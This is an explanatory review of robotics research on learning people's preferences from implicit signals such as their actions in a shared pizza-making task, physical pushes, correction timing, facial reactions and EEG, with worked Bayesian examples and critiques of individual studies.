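# How robots learn people's preferences from implicit signals and from data about other people

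## What is an implicit preference signal, and how can a robot learn from one?

Robots that work alongside people usually have information about what the job is, but much less about how a particular person likes it done. The person can tell the robot, but they also reveal a good deal by how they work, and a body of research in robotics and machine learning aims to use that information.

A person making a pizza while a robot arm passes the ingredients might always reach for the cheese before the sauce. Nobody has told the robot that cheese goes first, and the recipe doesn't require that order, since the same toppings end up on the pizza either way. But the robot's cameras record the reaching, and if the robot inferred the preference, it could have the cheese ready next time. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, set up a similar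 kitchen in a laboratory, with "cheese before sauce" among the possible preferences.

A *preference* is what a person wants from a task or its result beyond getting it done, such as an order of steps or a place for each object. *Explicit feedback* is a signal a person gives to teach or rate the robot, such as a button press, a rating or an answer to a question. An *implicit signal* is behaviour or a bodily reaction that carries information about a preference, though the person does not mean it as teaching. For example, pressing a "good" button when the robot hands over the cheese is explicit feedback, while reaching for the cheese is an implicit signal.

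Researchers define implicit feedback differently. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) counts feedback as implicit when software has to interpret it before use, and treats the person's intention as a separate matter. Under this definition, telling a household robot "I was not satisfied" is implicit because a program must turn the words into a score, even though the speaker means to teach the robot. Wiping a table again after the robot has finished, without meaning to teach it anything, is both implicit and unintended. Intention is the more useful test for a robot with a busy partner, because it separates feedback that takes extra effort from feedback the person gives just by doing the task.

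### Why busy people give little explicit feedback

In *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, Candon (2026) argues that people working with a robot are focused on the task, and that demanding constant feedback can frustrate them and cause them to disengage. Candon therefore considers it unrealistic in shared work to assume, as much of the research on teaching robots does, that the person is free to concentrate on teaching.

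People can give a robot little explicit feedback even when asked for it. In *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), 71 people played *Space Invaders* with a small humanoid robot as their teammate and were asked to praise or criticise its play using two keys. The median rate was about four presses a minute, though the robot's ship was moving and shooting the whole time, and rates ranged from zero to 160. A spoken reminder helped when it came just before the robot tried something new. Over the next ten seconds, these players pressed at a rate of about 22 a minute, compared with 7 for players who had not yet heard a reminder. But the response to a reminder fell from about 20 presses a minute in the first game that included one to 14 in the next. Of all presses, 83.5% were praise, which gives a robot little information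 about what to change.

People also tend to give less feedback over time. In the experiment in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), key presses rose early in training and then dropped steeply. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists several studies with the same decline, along with evidence that people praise a learning system more when they notice it improving. A robot therefore can't easily tell whether a person who gives no feedback is content, is busy, or has given up on it.

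Prompting people is the obvious remedy, and Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their participants sorted crates in a virtual workshop and could rate whether a robot co-worker kept enough distance from others. Of the 48 people who finished, four never gave a rating. Among the other 44, those who rated only when they felt like it gave 5.24 ratings on average in a session of up to 15 minutes, while those whom the system prompted gave 9.22, with no detectable increase in mental effort. But the prompted ratings were less informative. They were 93% positive, against 78% for the unprompted ones, and correlated much less strongly with how safe people later said they had felt. This suggests that more ratings are not necessarily better data, although some of the difference may come from the study's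 design, since the prompts appeared just as the robot finished a delivery.

The same work contains a review of how robots learn from human feedback during collaboration. Coroiu and colleagues screened 199 records and kept 20 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Going by their references, seven of the 20 asked people to choose between alternatives and seven collected ratings, including two that did both. Four used corrections, one used demonstrations and three mixed several formats. The review cites few studies of implicit signals: one that interpreted people's behaviour through cameras and sensors, one that used brain signals, and two that combined several kinds of measurement.

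That probably understates the work on implicit signals. The search used phrases such as "human feedback" and "user preference" in a single database, and the reviewers kept only studies that measured effects on both the person and the robot. The search could easily have missed a paper about inferring people's wishes by watching them if it used other terms. Still, explicit judgements dominate the research described as learning from human feedback. Half of the 20 studies were also pilots with fewer than 25 participants, which makes them weak evidence of how preferences vary between people.

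### From an action to a reward function

To learn from the reach for the cheese, a robot needs a way to represent what the person wants. This is usually a *reward function*, which scores states and actions by how well they match those wants. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for behaviour that scores highly. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, typically a *demonstration* (a recorded sequence of states and actions).

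Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and found that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Someone who reaches for the cheese may want cheese under the sauce, want to get the messy job over with, or care only about emptying the nearest container. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to pick one reward function, favouring those under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

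Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took a different route and kept all the candidates, each with a probability attached. The probabilities before the robot has seen any of the person's signals are the *prior*. The probabilities afterwards are the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects them:

posterior probability of r ∝ (probability of the observed choice if r is true) × (prior probability of r)

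where r is a candidate reward function.

The middle term needs a model of how people choose. A model in which people always take the best option breaks as soon as somebody grabs the wrong tub. The standard substitute is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, which assumes that people pick better options more often but not always. If the person chooses option c from a set of options C, then

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

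where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β is the *rationality coefficient*, and it sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the person never chooses anything but the best. For tasks where an early step pays off later, Ramachandran and Amir score each action by the total reward it leads to instead of its immediate reward.

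Economists and psychologists used this model long before roboticists did. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give one justification for it in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If all you know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to that. A bigger shortfall means a smaller β.

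They also show how widely the formula applies. Someone who hits a robot's off switch has chosen to have it stop rather than carry on, so the press is evidence that carrying on would have scored worse. To use the formula, though, the robot has to know what the options were, and often nobody has listed them. If the sauce was still in storage when the person took the cheese, then C contained only cheese, the formula gives that choice a probability of 1 under every hypothesis, and the robot should learn nothing from it. A robot that wrongly assumed the sauce was within reach would treat the same movement as evidence of what the person prefers.

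### The cheese and the sauce, worked through

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses. Under "cheese first", reaching for the cheese has reward 1 and reaching for the sauce has reward 0. Under "sauce first", the rewards are reversed. Both tubs are within reach, and β = 1.

A cheese-first person then reaches for the cheese with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73. A sauce-first person does so with probability 1 / (e + 1), or about 0.27. If the robot starts from an even prior, with 0.5 on each hypothesis, one reach for the cheese gives

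P(cheese first | cheese) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

A second reach, on the next pizza, raises this probability to 0.88. Each reach for the cheese multiplies the odds in favour of "cheese first" by e, about 2.72. This treats the reaches as separate pieces of evidence, which is only justified if nothing else explains them both. If the cheese tub is closer to the person's hand, ten reaches provide little more evidence of the person's preference than one.

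How much the robot infers from each choice depends on β. At β = 1, a sauce-first person still takes the cheese first about a quarter of the time. If the robot assumes β = 10 for that person, a single such slip would raise its probability for "cheese first" from 0.5 to 0.99995, making it almost certain of something false. Setting β too low is less harmful, because the robot learns slowly but doesn't become overconfident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) likewise found that overestimating β is especially harmful, and that a robot does better to estimate β from the person's behaviour than to assume a high value.

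### What other people's preferences add

The even prior in that calculation represents complete ignorance, but a robot's designers usually know something relevant. Ramachandran and Amir noted that the prior can include outside knowledge about a problem, such as the fact that similar situations in a dungeon game tend to have related rewards. The prior can also include what is known from data about other people.

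Say that nine people in ten are known to prefer sauce first. The prior on "cheese first" is now 0.1, and the same reach for the cheese gives

P(cheese first | cheese) = (0.73 × 0.1) / (0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9) = 0.23

So the robot should still guess that the person prefers sauce first, even after seeing them take the cheese. Out of 100 people, ten prefer cheese first, and about seven of them reach for the cheese. The other 90 prefer sauce first, but about 24 of them also reach for the cheese. Only about seven of the roughly 31 people the robot sees taking the cheese prefer it first.

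| Reaches for the cheese in a row | "Cheese first", even prior | "Cheese first", nine in ten prefer sauce first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

A *population prior* is a prior of this kind, over a single person's preferences but based on data about other people. It keeps the robot from reading too much into one ambiguous movement and gives it a sensible guess before the person has done anything. The disadvantage is that the robot is slower to learn unusual tastes. Someone who wants cheese first has to show it three times before the robot favors that preference, whereas once would have been enough with an even prior. The prior also offers little protection against a badly wrong β. With β set to 10, one reach for the cheese raises the robot's probability that the person wants cheese first from 0.1 to above 0.999, so the prior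 has almost no effect.

A single figure for the whole population is also a crude estimate of one person's preferences. Three main methods give a more precise one. *Collaborative filtering*, the technique behind many film and shopping recommendations, predicts a person's unknown preferences from their known ones and from the preferences of people who resemble them. If people who add the olives last also tend to start with the cheese, a robot that knows someone adds the olives last can guess that they start with the cheese. A second approach sorts people into a few types and works out which type a new person belongs to. *Meta-IRL* trains on many IRL problems at once and learns what reward functions tend to look like, so it can infer a new one from one or a few demonstrations.

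## How do a person's own actions in a shared task reveal preferences?

Someone who reaches for the cheese while making a pizza shows a robot how they like to work. But the robot fetches tubs and never puts cheese on a pizza, so to use what it sees, it needs a rule that connects what people do themselves with what they want done for them.

Candon and colleagues propose such a rule in PIE ("Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback"), a method for tasks with fixed roles. In their kitchen, the robot picks ingredients from storage and places them on a shared workspace, and the person adds them to the pizza or returns them. Both know the recipe, but the robot does not know how the person wants the two of them to carry it out.

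PIE splits the reward into two parts:

R = R_goal + κ × R_pref

R_goal, which the robot knows in advance, rewards progress on the recipe. R_pref rewards doing the job the person's way. The designer fixes the number κ (γ in the paper) beforehand to set how much preferences count relative to making the pizza. Candon and colleagues assume the two parts never conflict, so following a preference never means spoiling the pizza.

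Each part then splits into a share for the robot's action and a share for the person's. For preferences, this gives

R_pref = w · φ_R(s, a_R) + w · φ_H(s, a_H)

where s is the state of the kitchen and a_R and a_H are the actions of the robot and the human. φ_R and φ_H are lists of features that describe those actions, such as whether an action puts cheese ahead of sauce. The weights w, one per feature, represent how much the person cares about each.

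The method depends on the same w appearing in both terms. If a person's weights lead them to add cheese first, PIE assumes that they also want the robot to fetch it first. The robot can therefore infer w from the person's actions and use it to choose its own.

The pizza task has eight weights. Six cover the order of ingredients, and two cover how crowded the workspace may get, with a limit of one, two or four ingredients.

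### From actions and button presses to weights

Each time the person acts, the robot records that action as accepted and everything else the person could have done at that moment as rejected. If cheese, sauce and olives are on the workspace and the person adds the cheese, the robot records adding the sauce and adding the olives as rejected.

The robot learns in a similar way when the person rates its actions by pressing a button. After a "good" press, it counts the action it just took as accepted and the alternatives as rejected. After a "bad" press, it does the reverse.

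The robot then looks for the weights that make all this feedback most probable:

L(w) = Π [ Σ B(a) over accepted actions / Σ B(a) over accepted and rejected actions ]

B(a) = exp(β̂ × (R_goal(s, a) + κ × w · φ(s, a)))

The product runs over every piece of feedback so far. This is the Boltzmann-rational model again, extended to allow several actions on the accepted side. β̂ is the rationality coefficient the robot assumes, and it can differ between actions and presses. Including R_goal stops the robot from treating an action that advances the task as evidence of a preference. For example, if the recipe has no mushrooms, someone who returns the mushrooms is following the recipe, not showing a dislike of mushrooms.

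To search for good weights, the robot keeps a set of candidate lists, which start out random. After new feedback, it adjusts each candidate in the direction that raises log L most steeply. Each piece of feedback contributes

β̂κ × (average features of the accepted actions − average features of all the available actions)

to that direction, with each action weighted by B in both averages. The robot's estimate is the mean of the candidates.

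A simple example with a single weight shows how this method treats different signals. Suppose the feature is 1 for cheese and 0 for sauce and olives, all three are equally useful for the recipe, β̂ = κ = 1, and w starts at 0. When the person adds the cheese, the accepted average is 1 and the overall average is 1/3, so the slope is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 and w rises. A "good" press after the robot fetches the cheese has the same effect. A "bad" press after it fetches the sauce leaves cheese and olives as the accepted pair, so the slope is only 1/2 − 1/3 ≈ 0.17. The slope is smaller because the press rules out the sauce but doesn't show which of the other two the person wanted.

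PIE learns more from one press of the praise button than from one press of the criticism button. This is justified only if people who praise an action prefer it to every alternative. Someone who presses "good" for anything acceptable, or to be encouraging, would teach the robot preferences they don't have.

The set of candidates, which Candon and colleagues call a belief, isn't a Bayesian posterior. All the candidates move towards weights that fit the feedback, with no prior to constrain them, so their spread is a poor guide to how uncertain the robot should be. Because the candidates start at random, PIE also learns nothing from one person that could help with the next. One could change this by adding to log L the logarithm of a population prior.

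### Tests on simulated partners

Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on 100 simulated interactions of ten pizzas each, drawing the simulated partner's preferences at random each time. They measured the L2 error, the straight-line distance between the true list of weights and the robot's estimate. Averaged over three settings of β, the final error was 0.15 when the robot learned from both actions and presses, 0.24 with actions alone, and 0.25 with presses alone.

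Those presses were much better than a real person's. The simulated partner pressed a button at every step and never pressed the wrong one, whereas the *Space Invaders* players made about four presses a minute.

The error depended heavily on the setting of β. With both kinds of feedback, it was 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 10. The highest error, 0.44, came from presses alone when the robot assumed β̂ = 0.1. The presses were flawless, but the robot treated them as nearly random and so learned little from them.

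In a second set of simulations, the robot had the wrong β̂ for its partner's actions. The error rose, especially when the partner was erratic (β = 1) and the robot assumed a reliable one (β̂ = 10). A worse assumption about the presses raised the average error less, from 0.10 to 0.12. Errors were highest when both assumptions were wrong.

These results show that PIE can recover the weights of partners who behave according to its model. The simulated partners chose their actions with the Boltzmann formula and used the same w to judge the robot. Simulations of this kind can't show whether people do the same.

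### Tests on people

In the test, 21 people, 16 of them students, each made three pizzas with a robot arm. A second, tabletop robot talked to them and occasionally reminded them to give feedback using two lit buttons. Before the test, each participant made a practice pizza, which Candon and colleagues used to fit that person's two values of β̂.

Besides calculating the error in the weights, the researchers simulated a robot acting on each estimate and counted how many of its actions differed from the best ones under the participant's actual preference.

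| What the robot learned from | Error, simulated partners | Error, 21 people | Robot actions in conflict with the preference, 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and presses | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36% |
| Actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33% |
| Presses only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 47% |

The errors are several times larger than in simulation, though the robot had three pizzas to learn from rather than ten. Even at its best, it would have gone against the person's preference in a third of its actions.

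The differences between the rows are also uncertain. The overall test for an effect of feedback type gave p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Learning from presses alone did significantly worse than the average of the three conditions, but Candon and colleagues did not compare the conditions directly, and they advise caution. Adding presses to actions slightly lowered the error and slightly raised the number of conflicts, but both changes were about the size of the standard errors. So the study provides no good evidence that the presses added anything. The results weakly suggest that actions, which required no extra effort from participants, were at least as useful as presses.

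One limitation of the design is that Candon and colleagues ran PIE afterwards on the recorded data, so the robot never used what it learned. Participants therefore couldn't experience a robot that adapted to them or react to its mistakes.

Participants picked their preference from a menu, and an experimenter talked them through hypothetical situations to check that they understood it. This gave the researchers a known right answer to score against, which is hard to get any other way. But people who have just rehearsed a rule probably follow it more consistently than they follow their ordinary habits. The menu also makes the assumption of shared weights more likely to hold, because each participant chose one preference for the whole collaboration.

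In the dissertation that includes this work, Candon leaves open what a robot should do when signals conflict. PIE adds them up. If someone keeps adding cheese first but presses "good" whenever the robot brings the sauce first, the two signals push the same weight in opposite directions and partly cancel. The presses might be careless, or the person may want the robot to act differently from how they act themselves. PIE has no way to represent that second possibility.

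### Do people want a robot to work the way they do?

The most direct evidence comes from driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an automated car should copy its owner's style, as many researchers had assumed. Fifteen students first drove a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers with four automated drivers: one aggressive, one defensive, one that copied another participant and one that copied the student's own earlier driving. The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the drivers copied them, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out jerky steering so that nobody would recognise their own driving.

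Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, they preferred significantly more defensive driving than their own.

However, they didn't realise this. On each task, at least 80% chose the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was their own, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

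This study was small, and its main test treated ratings of four tasks by the same 15 people as separate data points. The pattern also varied by task. On one task, the students drove so cautiously that they preferred, on average, a more aggressive style than their own. Still, a later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some drivers preferred a style like their own. Most preferred a more passive style and rated their own lower.

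Driving is a hard case for shared weights because a passenger gives up control, and a gap that feels safe to the driver can feel too small to the passenger. The order of toppings, by contrast, is a property of the pizza, so someone who wants cheese under the sauce has an obvious reason to want the robot to bring the cheese first. Workspace preferences are somewhere in between, since a person may be happy with their own clutter but dislike someone else's.

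A less rigid version of PIE could give the robot its own weights, equal to the person's plus an offset:

w_R = w_H + d

The person's actions would then be evidence about w_H, and button presses would be evidence about w_R, and so about the offset d. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a similar system for automated cars, which can drive more or less aggressively than the user does. Data about other people could also help. If most drivers want a car to be more cautious than they are, a robot could start with that offset and adjust it for each person.

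In other tasks, shared weights could teach a robot the opposite of what a person wants. *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, 2023) describes a person who unloads a dishwasher with a robot and takes all the glasses because they don't trust the robot with them. If the features only describe which objects each partner handles, a robot using shared weights would conclude that handling glasses is good and start taking them too. PIE avoids this by requiring fixed roles, so a person's actions can't be a way of keeping a job for themselves. But this requirement also rules out much ordinary housework, where nobody has assigned the jobs.

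### Known features and short-sighted choices

PIE also needs a list of the features that might matter before it starts learning. Its eight weights can represent a preference for cheese before sauce or for a clear workspace, but not a wish to keep messy tubs away from one's sleeve. If someone with that wish keeps using the cheese first because it is the messiest tub, PIE will learn a preference about order and bring the cheese first even on a day when the sauce is messier. More data wouldn't fix this, because no setting of the eight weights represents the right explanation.

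PIE also adds its weighted features together, so it can't represent a preference for cheese first on some pizzas and sauce first on others unless a designer adds a feature for it. Basu and colleagues found that preferences depended on the driving task, which suggests that conditional preferences like this are common. Candon and colleagues list learning the features as future work. They also say that neural networks could replace the sum but would make the learned reward harder to interpret.

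PIE also assumes that people choose each action for its immediate reward. If someone adds the olives early just to make room on the workspace, PIE would wrongly infer a preference for adding them early. Candon and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable here because each action is a large step, such as adding a whole ingredient, and nearly every step earns some reward. For tasks where the reward comes much later, they say the robot would have to score actions by expected future reward, which makes the weights harder to compute.

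### When the robot shapes what the person does

A person at the workspace can use only what the robot has brought. PIE partly accounts for this because its rejected set contains only actions that were possible at the time.

That isn't enough if people go along with the robot for reasons outside the model. Suppose the robot always brings the sauce first, and the person would rather start with cheese. They can only add the sauce or send it back, and sending it back feels fussy, so they add it. Suppose adding the sauce is worth 2 more than returning it, or 1 more if the person wants cheese first. With β̂ = 1, the robot expects a cheese-first person to add the sauce with probability 0.73 and a sauce-first person with probability 0.88. Each time the person adds the sauce, the robot becomes a little more confident that they want sauce first. Starting from an even prior, its probability for "cheese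 first" falls to 0.45 after one pizza and 0.28 after five.

A robot that acts on its estimate could get stuck this way, because once it estimates that a person prefers "sauce first", it would tend to keep bringing the sauce first. The study with 21 people couldn't reveal such a loop because its robot chose ingredients using only the recipe and some randomness, and PIE ran only afterwards.

Zhao and colleagues build some of the robot's influence into their model of the person. Their robot learns which parts of a job a person wants to do themselves. The human-robot team's reward is the sum of a task reward, a reward for the robot's constraints, and a reward for the person's preferences about their own contribution. Both partners know the first two, but only the person knows the third.

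The robot assumes that the person picks an action expecting it to respond in the best possible way. If θ is a guess about the person's preferences, the value of a human action is

r(s, a_H | θ) = the highest team reward under θ that any robot action could achieve alongside a_H

and the person chooses by the Boltzmann-rational model, with r as the reward. This changes how the robot reads what people leave undone. Someone who walks past the silverware may not mind handling it at all. They may just expect the robot to take it.

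Zhao and colleagues also have a version of the robot that looks for informative situations. In one example, the team has to clear three bowls and one cup, and the robot is better at handling cups. If it takes the cup first, the person has only bowls to choose from and reveals nothing. If it takes a bowl first, the person can choose between a bowl and the cup. They pick the cup, which they like handling even more than the robot does, and the team's total reward is 25 instead of 22.

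Actively seeking information about a partner's preferences did not always improve a robot's performance. In 100 simulated clean-up tasks, the information-seeking robot ended up doing no better than the ordinary version, and it lost some reward in the first round while learning what its partner preferred. It did consistently better in a game where one player lures an enemy spaceship and the other shoots it. Waiting one turn let the robot see which role its partner wanted, whereas rushing to act as the lure forced the partner to shoot.

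The results also depended on the partner. When simulated partners acted to teach the robot, a rival method designed for such partners did better than both versions.

Zhao and colleagues then ran a pilot with five people. By the third round, teams with the information-seeking robot earned 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 72% for teams with the ordinary version. The method that treats people's actions as teaching reached 48%, and one that learned a single combined reward reached 62%. These results fit the idea that people busy with a task aren't trying to teach, but five people are too few to establish it, and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

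Their model covers preferences about the person's own contribution but, as they acknowledge, leaves out what the person wants the robot to do. PIE, by contrast, always treats the person's wishes about the robot and about themselves as the same. A household robot would need to handle both kinds of preference, since a person who wants to do the glasses may also care how the robot stacks the plates.

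Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, go further in making the robot steer. They look for "critical decision points", meaning states in which people with different goals would do different things next. The score for a state is

M(s) = Σ D(π_i, π_j)

where π_i is the distribution over next actions for someone pursuing goal i, D measures how much two such distributions differ, and the sum runs over every pair of goals. The robot plans a few moves ahead and favours actions that are useful for many goals and also lead to states where M is high.

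For example, salad and stew share many ingredients. If the robot starts filling the pan, it is guessing that the person wants stew. If it keeps gathering the shared ingredients instead, the person soon has to put the kale in either the pan or the bowl, and the robot learns from that choice which dish they are making.

In simulated cooking with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed 0.70 extra steps, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for the alternatives. The tests on a physical robot were demonstrations of two recipes, with one of the researchers as the partner.

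Ghose and colleagues infer which dish a person is making, which PIE assumes the robot already knows. But the same idea would work for preferences. To find out whether someone wants cheese or sauce first, a robot could put both tubs down together and see which one they use. If the person also wants only one ingredient on the workspace at a time, another preference in PIE's kitchen, the robot would have to go against that preference to learn about the order.

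## What can be learned from corrections, facial reactions, brain signals and the state of a room?

Besides doing the next step of the task, a person can reveal what they want by shoving the robot's arm aside, wincing at what it is doing, or keeping their kitchen a certain way. To learn from any such signal, a robot needs a way to measure it and a rule that relates the measurement to reward.

### Pushing the arm

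A robot arm might carry a mug to the table so high that the mug would break if it slipped, and a person might push the arm down. Most arms designed for safe contact use *impedance control*, which makes them give way like a spring and then return to the planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) treated the push as evidence that the reward function behind the path was wrong.

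Like PIE, their robot uses weighted features, here features of a path such as closeness to the table. When someone pushes, the robot first estimates the path they wanted by bending its planned path at the point of contact and spreading the bend smoothly along the rest. It then changes the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

If the bent path scores 6 for closeness to the table, the planned path scores 4, and α is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.2. The robot then plans the rest of the movement with the new weights. Because the push changed a weight and not just the path, the arm also stays low in parts of the movement where nobody touched it.

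This rule approximates the Boltzmann-rational model. It assumes that people favour paths with a higher reward but avoid pushing the arm far from its plan. It also includes a bell-shaped prior with variance α, centred on the robot's initial weights, so a robot with more confidence in those weights has a smaller α and learns more slowly. The initial weights could come from data about other people. Because of this approximation, the robot never discounts a push it should have expected. The tenth push changes the weights as much as the first if it bends the path equally, so learning stops only when the person stops pushing.

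Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, tried this learning arm and an ordinary one on three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. With the learning arm, they pushed with less force and for less time, and the cup's path was closer to the intended one. They rated how well it understood what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the ordinary arm, but found it no more predictable.

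The test was easy for the learning arm, which had to find only one weight per job and was compared with an arm that could not learn. The researchers could not observe people's own preferences, so they chose the right answer themselves and showed it to participants beforehand. The study therefore shows that pushes can convey a preference chosen in advance, but not how well they reveal people's own preferences.

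Real pushes can also be clumsy. Someone who presses a cup towards the table may tilt it by accident, and under the rule above the robot would learn that they like tilted cups. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, assume instead that people mean to change one feature at a time. For each feature, the robot works out how its path would shift if only that feature's weight changed. It then updates the weight whose shift best matches the push. They simulated a partner who tended to pull the cup towards their body while pushing it down. This partner corrected the arm during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 when the robot learned from every feature that changed.

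Like PIE, this method misreads people who care about something missing from its list of features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) points out that tracking uncertainty does not solve the problem, because the robot only compares its hypotheses with each other and never checks whether any of them is right.

### When people step in

All these methods compare the path the robot planned with the one the person wanted. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, also use the moment when the person intervenes. Their data consist of 876 corrections by 120 people. Each person supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects, and could interrupt it to give it a different path.

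Each correction produced two sets of comparisons. In the first, each point on the corrected path counts as better than the matching point on the path the robot was about to take. In the second, each moment before the intervention counts as better than the next, on the assumption that the robot's behavior gets steadily worse until the person steps in. Neural networks then learned to assign values that fit these comparisons.

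The researchers used the values to infer where the object was meant to go and to predict how soon the person would step in. Among the models trained on only one kind of comparison, the one that used the corrected path was best at finding the target, and the one that used the period before the intervention was best at predicting when the person would step in. In preliminary tests, their predictions were off by an average of about 1.2 and 0.9 seconds, respectively.

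Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that how and when people correct a robot provide complementary information. But their model that combined both did not perform significantly better on either task than the one trained only on the period before the intervention. This suggests that timing alone is surprisingly informative and that a robot may not need both.

The values also worked about as well for people whose data the networks had not seen. But because the task fixed the target, this is weak evidence about whether people share tastes. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the values to steer a robot, and their prediction test included only runs in which somebody stepped in, so it can't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

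Researchers describe pushes in conflicting ways. Bajcsy and colleagues base their method on pushes being intentional. Losey and colleagues agree, but also call them "implicit communication", and Jeon and colleagues describe them as leaking information. If a push is implicit when the person doesn't intend to teach, then some pushes are implicit and others aren't. Someone who grabs the robot's arm to save a mug teaches the robot only as a by-product, while someone who pushes the arm so that it will do better next time is teaching it intentionally, as were the ten participants whom Bajcsy and colleagues told to correct the robot. The timing of a correction is more clearly implicit, because people rarely time their corrections to inform the robot.

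### Facial reactions

A facial reaction takes less effort than a physical correction but is harder to interpret. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. They trained a neural network on the reactions of people whose wishes they already knew, rather than deciding in advance what each expression means.

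Seventeen participants watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The researchers knew what the participants wanted the taxi to do because they had tied the participants' pay to its score. They told the participants only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

Software measured facial movements and head pose in the videos, and the network learned to predict from these measurements which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The network had no information about the taxi's actions, so the researchers could try it on other tasks. To learn from a new viewer, the taxi's software starts with equal probabilities for every possible ranking of the three objects, then updates them by Bayes' rule using the network's predictions.

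The viewers' reactions gave only a faint signal. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects from the reactions, and only one did significantly better than chance. The network also beat chance on episodes it had not trained on. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi did better than random play in nine sessions. In seven sessions, it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour.

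A modified version of the network ranked eight runs of a robot arm sorting rubbish, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one. This figure comes from reactions averaged across viewers. Averaging reduces noise but also removes the differences between people that a robot would need to learn a personal preference. In this study, the pay scheme had already given everyone the same preference.

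The viewers also had no task besides watching. *REACT* (2024) provides nonverbal reactions and explicit ratings from people who were taking part in a task with a robot. Its analyses suggest that reactions may become more muted as people spend longer with the robot. A network trained on people's first few minutes could therefore mistake a regular user's blank face for indifference, and most models take little account of how long someone has spent with the robot.

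Cui and colleagues left the use of gaze to future work. It could be useful in a kitchen, since people often look at a tub before reaching for it. But a glance at the sauce could mean the person is checking that it is out of the way.

### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, the recording often contains a characteristic pattern, the *error-related potential*. People produce it involuntarily, so in principle a robot could use it as feedback without interrupting them.

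Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this pattern as a reward. They trained a small neural network, the decoder, on public recordings of 12 people watching a robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. In each round of training, it learned from 11 people and the researchers tested it on the twelfth. For every two-second stretch of EEG, it estimates the probability p that an error-related potential is present, which gives a reward of

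r_EEG = 1 − p

The robot receives a weighted share of this reward in addition to a reward for completing the task and penalties for collisions. Decoding accuracy was between 70% and 90% for most people, but only slightly above chance for some.

The task was for a simulated arm to pick up a can and put it in a marked place without hitting four obstacles. Kim and colleagues compared three reward schemes:

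| Reward | Success rate late in training | Path efficiency (1 = ideal length) |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion and collisions only | 0% | 0.60 |
| The same, plus decoded EEG | 39% | 0.59 |
| The same, plus a hand-written reward for following a good path | 54% | 0.74 |

Kim and colleagues describe the EEG results as comparable to those with the hand-written reward. The 15-point gap is large but uncertain, because success rates varied widely. The EEG reward was clearly better than the sparse reward in the first row. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment and figures, so the two texts count as one study.

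The main problem is that nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed old recordings of people watching a different robot, so viewers' opinions of the arm could not have determined which movements came with an error signal. The experiment shows that an arm can learn from a noisy decoder, but not that brain signals reveal how a person wants it to move.

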